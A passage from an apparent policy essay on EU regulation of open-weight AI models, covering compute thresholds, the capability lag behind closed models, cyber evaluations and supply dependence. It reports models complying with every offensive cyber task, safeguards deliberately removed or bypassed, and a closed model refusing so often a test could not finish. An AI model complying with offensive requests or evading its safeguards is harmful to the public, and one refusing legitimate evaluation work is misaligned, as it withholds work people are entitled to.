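| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

All three open models are far more capable than GPT-4, but only GPT-4 is above the threshold. Developers of such models can claim the exemptions if their licences qualify, unless the Commission designates the models individually. Reddel wanted the rules to focus on the most capable models, but the compute threshold no longer reliably does this for open-weight models.

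### The evidence since 2024

Open models have stayed close behind closed ones. Epoch AI estimated the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. These estimates may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis, compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make the four-month lag closer to eight months.

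Reddel's list of severe harms includes cyberattacks. AISI tested models' cyber capabilities on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* used different tests and estimated a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities for the next version, GLM-5.3.

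A limit on the most advanced models therefore delays the spread of dangerous capabilities by months, unless it also binds the open developers who catch up. AISI treats this gap as time for defenders to prepare. The delay is useful, but less so than keeping dangerous capabilities out of circulation, and Europe cannot secure even the delay alone. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* notes that Chinese models now dominate the use of open weights. EU law can regulate how companies offer these models in Europe, but it can't stop their release elsewhere.

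Adoption of open models has also strengthened the case for openness since Reddel spoke. In June 2026, US export controls briefly took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline worldwide, according to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a Chinese commentary citing the Financial Times. European companies learned that a foreign government could cut off a closed model overnight. The company Lindy reportedly cut its running costs by about 95 per cent by switching from Claude to a DeepSeek model. Siemens has built Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models into its engineering software.

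Nobody can recall or switch off weights that a company has already downloaded. Reddel counted this as a danger, but here it protects the user. The Centre for Future Generations replies that relying on Chinese models replaces one dependency with another. It now wants public bodies in the EU to buy from European open-weight developers, alongside release standards that require more evidence of safety as models become more capable.

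The evidence that open models could be misused is stronger than the evidence that people have done harm with them. The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in tests by the safety non-profit SaferAI. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. The Centre for Future Generations counts thousands of freely available models whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed. But in July 2025, Özcan and her co-authors wrote that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. They warned against treating this as evidence of safety, which is reasonable given how quickly the models are improving, but the worst harms in Reddel's argument were still a forecast.

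Closed models are not secure either. Another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of ways to bypass the safeguards of models from Google and xAI. But those companies can fix their models, which supports Reddel's point about control.

Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.
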